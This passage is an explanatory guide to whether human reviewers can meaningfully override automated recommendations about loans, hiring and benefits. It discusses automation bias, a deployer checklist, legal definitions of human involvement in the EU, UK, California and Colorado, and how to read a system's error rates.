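# Can a Human Reviewer Meaningfully Override an Automated Recommendation? The Questions to Ask

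## What an override is and which questions decide whether it is possible

Organisations use automated systems to recommend decisions about people, such as whether a bank should grant a loan, which applicants a company should interview, or how much help an employment office should offer someone out of work. Often a person reviews the recommendation and is free to reject it, and lawmakers rely on that person as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they commonly called for limits on fully automated decisions and room for human discretion. The safeguard works only if the reviewer can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one and can act on that judgement.

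The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a hypothetical example in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its guide for organisations that design such reviews. A company monitors its staff with an algorithm. A manager gets an automatic email reporting that one of her employees is underperforming, and she sees at once that it names the wrong person. But she can't correct the mistake, because nobody has told her how to change anything in the system.

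An error in the name is the easy case, because anyone who knows the staff can see it. The manager lacks only a control that removes the alert, a rule that lets her use it, and some assurance that the correction will reach whoever acts on the alert later. If the alert names the right employee, a warehouse worker who clocked in late because he had been to the dentist (also the authority's example), she also needs a fact that the algorithm never had and the time to look for it. If there was no dentist and the data are correct, but she thinks well of the man despite his low score, she needs more to act sensibly on that opinion. She would have to know how often such scores turn out wrong in warehouses like hers, for which workers, and how strong a reason she needs before her judgment should outweigh the score.

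### The terms

A recommendation is the output of an automated system (a score, rank, label or proposed action) that a person may accept or reject before it takes effect, or reconsider afterwards. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the recommendation stands in a particular case. Regulators also call the reviewer an assessor or an operator. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and it is often not the developer that built the system.

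An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. It is correct if it replaces a wrong recommendation with the right decision, and mistaken if it does the reverse. (With more than two options, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which is neither correct nor mistaken in this sense.) Counting overrides does not distinguish the correct ones from the mistaken ones. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and override 80. If 50 of those overrides are correct and 30 mistaken, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 80. If 30 are correct and 50 mistaken, it rises to 120. The override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers reject, is 8 per cent in both cases.

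Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it did not flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A radiologist commits an error of commission if she accepts a wrong "suspicious" rating although the image shows healthy tissue. She commits an error of omission if she overlooks a visible tumour because the software did not mark it. A reviewer who had no access to such evidence was uninformed rather than biased, so training on bias will not help her.

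The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens defines the term a little differently, as overestimating how accurate an algorithm is. But a tired reviewer may click through a list without holding any belief about the algorithm's accuracy, so it is safer to measure behaviour. The authority also warns of the opposite fault, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a system that is more accurate than they are and so override it mistakenly.

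### Three points at which a person can review

What a reviewer can see and change depends a lot on when she gets the recommendation. The same loan-scoring software can be used in three different procedures.

The bank may treat the score as advice. A loan officer reads the application with the score beside it, and the decision is hers. She can ask for another payslip, offer a smaller loan, or ignore the score. She can also form her own view before looking at the score, a technique known as cognitive forcing, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests as a test of whether there is real room for human judgment. This kind of review gives her the most freedom, though the score still influences her. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example of such influence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).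 From 2017, police in Durham used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation and frequently went along with the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone doesn't establish that, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. We would need to know what they did when it was wrong.

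In another bank, the software drafts a refusal and the officer approves it. She sees a finished proposal, perhaps with a score and a few reasons, and may only be able to approve or reject it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers review less meaningful when it only checks the output, because the decision has essentially already been made, but it accepts that a thorough human analysis at this stage can still count. If the bank sends her only refusals, she will never see applicants whom the software wrongly accepted. For systems that select people for investigation, one remedy in the Dutch guide is to mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select.

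A third bank lets the software refuse applicants outright, and a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant complains. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human intervention in some such situations. Unlike the other two officers, this reviewer has the applicant's own account, which may reveal that the bank recorded his salary wrongly. She can reverse the refusal and correct the file, but she cannot give him back the flat he lost in the meantime. She also sees only the cases of people who knew enough to complain, so she never sees loans that were wrongly approved. For reasons like these, the EDPS concentrates on review before an output takes effect.

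### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and her co-authors, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, asked what effective human oversight requires. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk and derive the requirements from that. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, she knows of the danger and the action, she is able to carry the action out, and she wants to. Each of these four conditions leads to questions that a deployer can answer.

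Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer needs more or less of it depending on the job. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that a reviewer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's decisions. The practical questions are whether the rules permit an override, whether the software has a control for it, and whether the new decision remains in place through the end of the process.

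Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would result. Her knowledge need not be perfect, but most of the difficulty is in determining what is enough. Somebody must know how often the system is wrong in this setting, meaning the place, population, period and purpose of the deployer's use. Somebody must also know its failure conditions, the describable circumstances in which it errs more often than usual. The reviewer must be able to recognise an out-of-domain case, one so unlike the cases on which the developer built and tested the system that its measured accuracy does not apply. She also needs an override threshold, the probability of error above which overriding is expected to do less harm than following the recommendation. This threshold is lower where a wrong recommendation does great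 harm and a mistaken override does little.

Self-control, in this scheme, is the ability to choose any course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Time, workload, fatigue and fear all fall under this condition. Staff in Polish employment offices rarely went against a profiling algorithm because they expected punishment for errors, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The EDPS restates the four conditions and calls this one "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. That version nearly repeats causal power and leaves out inattention, so the original is more useful for planning shifts.

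A reviewer has fitting intentions when they want to do the job the review exists for. A deployer can undermine those intentions even if it hires well-meaning people. The EDPS describes how, in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. It also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. So one has to ask what the reviewer's targets reward.

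Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They argue that the other three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens. It follows that a deployer who withholds those conditions cannot fairly blame the reviewer afterwards. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link. Participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less connected to its crash, and less knowledgeable, than those who had one. These self-reports do not show that people with a choice catch more errors.

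The four conditions rest on argument. A person who meets all of them is in a position to catch errors but can still override the wrong cases. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge how little evidence there is that people and systems together reliably decide better than either does alone. A practical checklist therefore needs a question about whether overrides improve decisions, which none of the conditions covers.

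### The checklist

The question of authority comes first because it is easy to check and the other answers hardly matter if the reviewer lacks it. The seeded errors in one row of the table are wrong recommendations that a deployer places among real ones to see whether reviewers notice.

| Question | When to ask it | Answer that suffices | Document or measurement that proves it | If the answer is no |
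|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer reject the recommendation, and does her decision take effect? | Once per system | The rules permit it, the software has a working control, and later steps use her decision | Task description; a trial override followed through to the final letter or payment | Repair the rule or the software; until then treat the decisions as fully automated |
| Can she do so without penalty? | Once per system, and whenever targets change | An override made in good faith costs her nothing | Performance targets; confidential interviews; override rates by team | Remove the target or the practice that deters her |
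| Does the deployer know how often the system errs in this setting? | Once per system and setting | A rate for each kind of error, from recent cases in the same place, population and use | Local test report with dates and number of cases | Test on past local cases; meanwhile let reviewers decide without the recommendation |
| Does the deployer know the conditions in which it fails? | Once per system, and after every update | A list of failure conditions that a reviewer can recognise from a file | Error rates by group and by type of input; incident log | Analyse the known errors; send suspect types of case to full human assessment |
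| Is this case of the kind the system was built for? | In every case | The person and the data resemble those on which the developer tested it | Developer's statement of intended use, set against the case file | Set the recommendation aside and decide from the file |
| Does the evidence justify an override? | In every case, against a threshold set once | The reviewer can name evidence that puts the chance of error above the override threshold | Written threshold; reasons in the case record | Let the recommendation stand, or look for more evidence if an error would be costly |
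| Does the reviewer have enough time? | Once per system, and when caseloads change | She can read the file and check a doubtful fact, even on a busy day | Timed reviews; caseload figures | Cut the caseload, or review fewer cases properly |
| Has training taught her to spot wrong recommendations? | For each reviewer, at intervals | She catches seeded errors at a rate the deployer fixed beforehand, without rejecting many sound recommendations | Results of the seeded-error test | Retrain her, and do not count her review as a safeguard yet |
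| Do the overrides improve decisions? | At regular intervals | Final decisions contain fewer or less costly errors than the recommendations alone would have | Outcomes or independent reassessment of both overridden and accepted cases | Find out which overrides do harm and change the guidance; failing that, redesign or withdraw the system |

Only two of these questions come up again in every case: whether the system was built for a case like this, and whether the evidence justifies an override. When a system works well, the answer to the second is usually "no", so that answer is not a defect. The deployer can find out whether overrides improve decisions only from cases that reviewers have already decided. The deployer should settle the other six questions before it relies on the review, because a reviewer cannot make up for a failure to do so. For example, she can hardly judge whether a case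 is outside the system's domain if nobody has written down what that domain is.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which people had to work such things out as they went. Specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to recheck every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or to use what they understood of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points. They asked for, among other things, a clear statement of their role and some insight into what the system could do. The study covered only four workshops of three people each and examined what participants experienced and wanted, so it gives little indication of how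 many errors a better-briefed group would catch. It does suggest that reviewers briefed by the deployer beforehand might use their 15 seconds an answer better, by focusing on borderline grades and the system's likely mistakes.

### How two published checklists compare

In May 2026 the EDPS published its own *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, for EU institutions to assess themselves. One part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. It covers documented responsibilities, training that uses known failure cases, plain-language summaries of the system's logic, confidence scores, a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and channels for appeal. It also calls for reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. The other part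 applies to systems supervised by operators who have the authority to intervene. Here the EDPS asks whether the task description explicitly mentions overriding, whether operators can halt the whole system without reprisal, whether each shift's workload is capped, and whether the institution records all overrides and regularly injects anomalies to test operators' attention.

The EDPS states in a disclaimer that the list is meant for reflection and for finding gaps, and was not designed as a formal test of compliance. Ticking every box therefore does not show that an institution's reviews satisfy the law. The items on authority are in the part that applies only where operators already have authority, so an institution whose reviewers have none could fill in the other part and never see those items.

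The EDPS list includes neither the evidence that would justify an override nor the system's error rate in the setting where the institution uses it. The closest items are training on "capabilities/limits" and confidence scores, but a confidence score is the system's own estimate and may be inaccurate in a new population. The EDPS also recommends tracking how often operators override, and says elsewhere in the document that a system needing frequent intervention should not be in production. But distrustful reviewers may often override a good system, and inattentive reviewers may rarely override a bad one, so an institution can't interpret the override rate without knowing the local error rate.

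The Dutch guide is a set of open questions under four headings (human, technology and design, process, governance) for those who design a review and those who carry it out. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says it is "not a checklist", since not every question fits every process. The authority published a draft for consultation in March 2025, and the draft goes further than the EDPS list on evidence. It asks on what basis assessors should "potentially go against the algorithm", and suggests that the organisation may write guidelines for cases that need correction. It does not say what such a basis would be or how strong it must be. The draft also has assessors learn how often the algorithm makes mistakes and recognise when its output is likely to be wrong. It does not ask for a separate error rate for each setting, so a developer's overall figure from another country would answer the question.

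According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version came out on 23 July 2025 with the same four headings and includes override rates among the things to monitor. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority's press release for the final guide, mentions that respondents had suggested particular questions, so wording borrowed from the March draft is worth checking against the July text. The guide is meant to help organisations whose human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated under the GDPR. It does not settle when an outcome counts as a decision.

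The two documents work well together in an audit. The EDPS items mostly require records that an auditor can request, such as task descriptions, override logs and the results of injected anomalies. Many of the Dutch questions, such as whether reviewers feel free to criticise the algorithm, are best put to the reviewers themselves. The auditor will have to add the local error rate and the standard of evidence herself.

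## Does the reviewer have the authority to override?

The manager in the Dutch example knew that the alert named the wrong employee but could do nothing about it. Her employer could still have told a regulator that managers were free to disagree with the system. Authority to override has four parts: formal power to change the outcome, a working way to change it before the harm occurs, access to the material needed to judge the case, and freedom from penalty for disagreeing. Any of these can be missing while the others are in place.

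### How to check each part

To check a reviewer's formal power, an auditor can start with the job description and the written procedure, which should specify who may change the outcome and what they may change it to. A loan officer who may only approve or refuse can't correct a harsh score by offering a smaller loan. Some procedures require a supervisor to countersign every override but not acceptances. The supervisor then holds the power, so the auditor should ask about the supervisor. Some reviewers can also change outcomes in only one direction. For example, a fraud investigator may be allowed to add people to the inspection list but not remove them.

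An auditor can check whether an override reaches the final decision by arranging a trial override in the live system, ideally on the record of a colleague who has agreed to it. The reviewer rejects a recommendation, and the auditor follows the case until the letter goes out or the money arrives. She should look for copies of the old score in other departments and for a nightly update that restores it, and she should note when each step happens. If a benefits office suspends payments at midnight and the reviewer opens the case at nine the next morning, every override comes too late to prevent a missed payment. A job description does not show whether overrides take effect, and a test environment is a poor substitute for the live system because organisations often disconnect it from the systems that send letters and pay people.

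An auditor can easily test access by picking ten closed files at random and asking the reviewer to find, from her own account, any evidence that would have shown the recommendation to be wrong. For the warehouse worker who had been to the dentist, the appointment letter may be in a personnel folder that his manager has no permission to open.

Penalties for overriding are harder to find, because few organisations write down that disagreeing with the system can harm a reviewer's career. The auditor can read the appraisal targets, bonus rules and recent disciplinary cases, and then talk to reviewers in confidence. She can also compare override rates before and after a target changed. A sharp fall suggests that reviewers are responding to the target, provided the system and the kind of cases stayed the same.

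### What the law counts as human involvement

Lawmakers use human review in two ways, and the difference affects what an organisation will want to claim. Under the GDPR, its UK counterpart and California's privacy rules, a real human role exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2026 Act instead require organisations to provide human oversight or review in certain cases.

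Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person state their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who approves everything. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

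In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the automated step and the human one took place in different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because only the agency could explain the score and it would not be required to.

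A loan officer may have full formal power to depart from a score, and the score may still count as the decision. The Court did not set a percentage at which this happens. A bank that wants to show that its officers decide should record how often applicants with low scores get a loan and what else the officers looked at. Showing that the score is usually right would not help, because the test is how heavily the bank relies on it.

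The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developer and deployer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output and can stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An override function is of little use if the deployer forbids reviewers to use it, so an auditor needs evidence from both. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

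The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed much the same question under the old law. In its guidance on AI and data protection, it expects reviewers to check a recommendation actively, weigh other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO has been revising its guidance on automated decisions to fit the new provisions. A consultation draft can still change, so an auditor who cites the ICO should record which version she used and whether it was final.

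California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This is the clearest definition so far, and it gives businesses the strongest incentive to meet it, because the rules on automated decisions do not apply to a decision made with this kind of involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that these rules start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's Act, but have a very different threshold.

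### Colorado's Act and the score that a manager has seen

Colorado passed a law on artificial intelligence in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A system falls under the Act if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in such a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) confirms that there is no general exception for human review. The CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, had asked for rules that tighten this standard, and contrasted it with California's.

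Somebody who receives an adverse outcome from a covered system may ask for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by an individual whom the deployer has designated and who has authority "to approve, modify, or override" the decision. The definition then adds four conditions:

- she considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- she has training in conducting the review;
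- she "does not default to the system output";
- she has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it.

This definition requires the reviewer to have both formal power and access to material, and the developer has to help with access. From January 2027, developers must give deployers a statement of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. Developers may protect trade secrets, but a reviewer who cannot learn the principal factors behind a score does not meet the definition.

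The hardest condition to prove is that reviewers do not default to the system's output. A reviewer who accepts forty sound recommendations in a row has not defaulted if she opened the file each time and found nothing wrong, but a log of outcomes alone would look the same if she had opened none of them. To tell the difference, the deployer would need records of what each reviewer consulted, or a test with deliberately inserted errors.

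The definition also leaves out timing and penalties. The Act gives a right to review only after the adverse outcome, so the review may come too late to prevent harm. The deployer also owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review (2026), the adopted rules make this depend on factors such as possible harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review on this ground has to support its decision with specific evidence.

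#### The presumption in the adopted rules

The Colorado Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Their most important provision for a reviewer concerns the person who makes the original decision, before any review on request, and determines whether the Act applies to the system.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption therefore arises as soon as a recruiter sees the score. The employer can rebut it with evidence about the person who decided, including evidence that she:

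- carried out an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- had the subject-matter expertise for it.

The employer can also point to a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. A manager reads every candidate's work samples, interviews them all and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but according to the rule, she can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". Staney explains that if she instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal.

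The employer in the easier version would want interview notes that predate the decision, written comments on the work samples, and a calendar showing when the manager held the interviews and reviewed the samples. It would also want a document that establishes her authority, such as a job description that allows her to choose a candidate with a low score. If she once hired someone the system had ranked near the bottom, the employer would want to include that file too. The file would show that she was able to disagree with the system, but not that her choice was better. An employer that encouraged a few overrides just to have them on record would learn nothing about the quality of its decisions.

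Many real cases fall between the two versions. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that receives several hundred applications, ranks them with an AI tool and mainly interviews the people at the top. Suppose the manager interviews twenty people carefully. Her notes are good evidence of independent judgment about those twenty, but not about the applicant ranked 300th, whom she never considered and so had no chance to override the tool on. This applicant's case fits a second trigger the law firm lists, under which an output may materially influence a decision if the employer uses it to filter or narrow the information that the decision-maker considers.

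If the rebuttal succeeds, the system did not materially influence the decision, and the Act's duties do not arise from it. If it fails, Staney reports that a rejected candidate must get an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and an answer to any request for more information within 15. The employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The Act also requires notice before the employer uses a covered system. An employer that relies on the rebuttal and gives no notice will have broken this rule if its evidence later proves too thin, so giving notice anyway is probably safer.

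#### How the drafts differed

Much of the published advice on Colorado describes earlier drafts, so its date matters. The August 2026 draft offered two standards for material influence. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, explained that both included a rebuttable presumption but differed in how hard it would be to rebut. One factor was whether the decision-maker had authority to reach or change the decision based on her own analysis. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the presumption in the interim draft of 6 October arose if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption, and a mismatch is now evidence for rebutting it. An employer that prepared for the October version might wrongly assume that its overrides fall outside the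 presumption.

The August draft also dealt with the person who reviews a rejection on request. Seyfarth, a law firm, reported that where feasible this reviewer had to be independent of the original decision-maker and could not be that person's subordinate. This is sensible for any deployer, whatever the final wording, because a junior employee who has to reverse her own manager has only formal authority. The same draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), called for the notice to a rejected person to describe the role of any human reviewer. Trying to write that description is useful because if nobody in the organisation can say in two sentences what the reviewer did, she probably did very little.

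Business groups objected to the presumption before the Department adopted it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the Department should narrow it to the statutory standard. He has a point, because the Act requires an output to affect the outcome, and a manager can look at a score and ignore it. But only the employer can know whether she ignored it, and a rejected applicant cannot find out. Placing the burden of proof on the employer, who has the records, seems reasonable as long as a conscientious employer can meet it, and the hiring example suggests that one can. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and considered an informal promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan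 around.

#### The xAI lawsuit and the stay

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state cannot enforce it yet. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and a federal court stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general, according to the National Law Review. The new Act removed the algorithmic discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit, which made many of xAI's claims moot, but the case remained open.

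Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the Act's status as of 27 November. The rules had been adopted but were not yet final. The attorney general must first issue an opinion on them, and they become final 20 days after publication. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the Act. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. The attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, and xAI may decide not to file one.

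According to Staney, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, companies have 60 days to cure a violation, and individuals gain no new right to sue. So an employer faces little immediate risk. But it cannot reconstruct in 2027 what a manager read before a decision in January, so it makes sense to start keeping a record now.

The table compares the tests as they stood in early December 2026.

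| Law | What the human role decides | What the reviewer needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a decision is "solely" automated | Authority and competence to change it, and a look at all relevant data; after SCHUFA, the score itself may be the decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether a high-risk system has the required oversight | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system; competence, training, authority and support | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
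| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether a decision is "solely" automated | "Meaningful" involvement, which the Act leaves undefined; under ICO guidance, active checking and authority to disagree | In force |
| California privacy regulations | Whether the technology "substantially replaces" human decisions | Ability to interpret the output; analysis of it with other relevant information; authority to make or change the decision | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
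| Colorado, review on request | Whether a person with an adverse outcome has had a meaningful review | Authority to approve, modify or override; primary evidence; training; no defaulting to the output; knowledge of its limits and main factors | From 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| Colorado, rebuttal of the presumption | Whether the Act covers the system's use in the decision | Evidence of independent analysis, enough time, authority and expertise | Rules adopted but not final; enforcement on hold |

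An organisation operating in several of these places could design one review that meets the Colorado definition and comes close to satisfying the others. Nearly all the definitions include, in some form, authority to change the decision and attention to evidence beyond the output. But none covers what happens to a reviewer who disagrees.

### Targets that punish disagreement

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, shows why that omission matters. The insurer sells Medicare Advantage plans, privately run versions of the public insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, reported that the staff managing these cases had to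 keep stays within 3 per cent of the prediction, an internal target the company later narrowed to 1 per cent.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager could not have added a day without missing it. If it applied to her average, she could have added days for one patient only by taking them from another. Either way, she would not have needed a formal ban on overriding to understand what her employer wanted.

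Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined or fired employees who departed from the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The case then moved to discovery. The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, so the account of targets and firings remained an allegation.

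The complaint's often-repeated figure that the tool is wrong 90 per cent of the time is based on the share of appealed denials that ended in the patient's favour. By the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, from which we can infer almost nothing about the other 9,980. The allegation about targets is more useful to an auditor, because she can test it elsewhere by asking for the appraisal form. Any measure of closeness to the system's output is a warning sign, as is a measure of volume if an override takes much longer than an acceptance.

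### Reasons for overriding and reasons for agreeing

A milder penalty for overriding is extra work. In many systems the reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click, but has to fill in a box, choose a code or write to a supervisor to reject it. The Polish profiling system, discussed in a later section, had a rule of this kind. A tired reviewer with a doubtful case and a long queue will tend to accept. Overriding also leaves her more exposed if something goes wrong, because an investigator can criticise her signed explanation, while an acceptance leaves no record of her reasoning.

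Organisations have a serious reason for such rules, though. Reviewers with unlimited discretion may treat similar people differently, and may bring back the prejudice the system was supposed to reduce. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated as low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The European Commission's experiments in hiring and lending also gave little sign that reviewers correct unfairness.

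This is a good argument for asking reviewers to explain their decisions, but not for asking only those who disagree with the system. A biased reviewer can also agree selectively. She might look hard for excuses to override the system when it refuses a loan to someone like herself, but accept its other refusals without opening the file. Most of the unfairness would then lie in the refusals she accepted, which she never had to explain. Kentucky's judges had to explain their overrides, and the disparity still appeared.

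So a deployer should require reasons for acceptances as well as overrides. At one minute per explanation, a reviewer with 100 cases a day would spend an hour and forty minutes writing them. Where that is too much, the software can ask for a reason for every override and for a random tenth of acceptances, which adds about nine minutes if she accepts nearly everything. She should not know in advance which acceptances the software will pick. The explanation can be a single line, but it has to mention a fact from the file other than the score, such as "payslips confirm the income shown", rather than just "agree with the system".

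The deployer can also limit the grounds for an override without taking away the reviewer's authority to make one. For instance, it may forbid a loan officer from relying on an applicant's accent or manner, provided she can still use any relevant fact about his finances. The same limits should apply when she accepts the recommendation. If overrides need a second signature because the stakes are high, some acceptances should need one too.

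Written reasons also help the person affected by the decision. In a comment on the Colorado rules, Kerry Thornhill argued that people need decision-specific reasons and a record of what reviewers actually considered, as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* sets out. An auditor can use the same record to compare twenty overrides with twenty acceptances from the same month, checking whether each stated reason matches a document in the file and whether the reviewer opened that document before deciding.

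## Is the system's performance known in this setting?

A reviewer with full authority to override a recommendation still has to decide how much weight to give it. Developers often provide a single accuracy figure from their own tests, which averages over other people in other places and combines different kinds of error. To judge a particular case, the reviewer needs separate figures for different kinds of error, measured on similar cases.

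### Four measures and a worked example

When a system flags people who may have a condition, such as a disease, its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

Calibration matters when the output is a probability. A system is well calibrated if about 30 per cent of the cases it scores at 30 per cent turn out positive, and likewise for other scores.

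The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people in two places if the system has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity in both.

| | 20 per cent have the condition | 2 per cent have it |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| With the condition, not flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Without the condition, flagged | 80 | 98 |
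| Without the condition, not flagged | 720 | 882 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Share of all recommendations that are right | 88% | 90% |

Where the condition is common, a reviewer who rejects flags without evidence of her own will be wrong two times in three. Where it is rare, about six flags in seven are false, so she should expect to clear most of the flagged people she reviews. A flagged person there is still seven times as likely as the average person to have the condition, which is a good reason to open the file but not to act before reading it.

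In both places, the system's sensitivity is 80%, so it misses one in five people who have the condition. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases can do nothing about those misses. The system's specificity determines how many false alarms she has to clear.

Overall accuracy is slightly higher in the second setting, even though the flags are much less reliable there. A system that never flagged anyone in that setting would be 98 per cent accurate, because only 2 per cent of people there should be flagged.

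If the scores are well calibrated, the reviewer can read a score of 30 as a 30% chance and compare it with her override threshold. Otherwise she can use the scores only to rank cases. A system that doubled every true risk would still rank people perfectly, but anyone who took its scores literally would act too often.

### The Epic sepsis model

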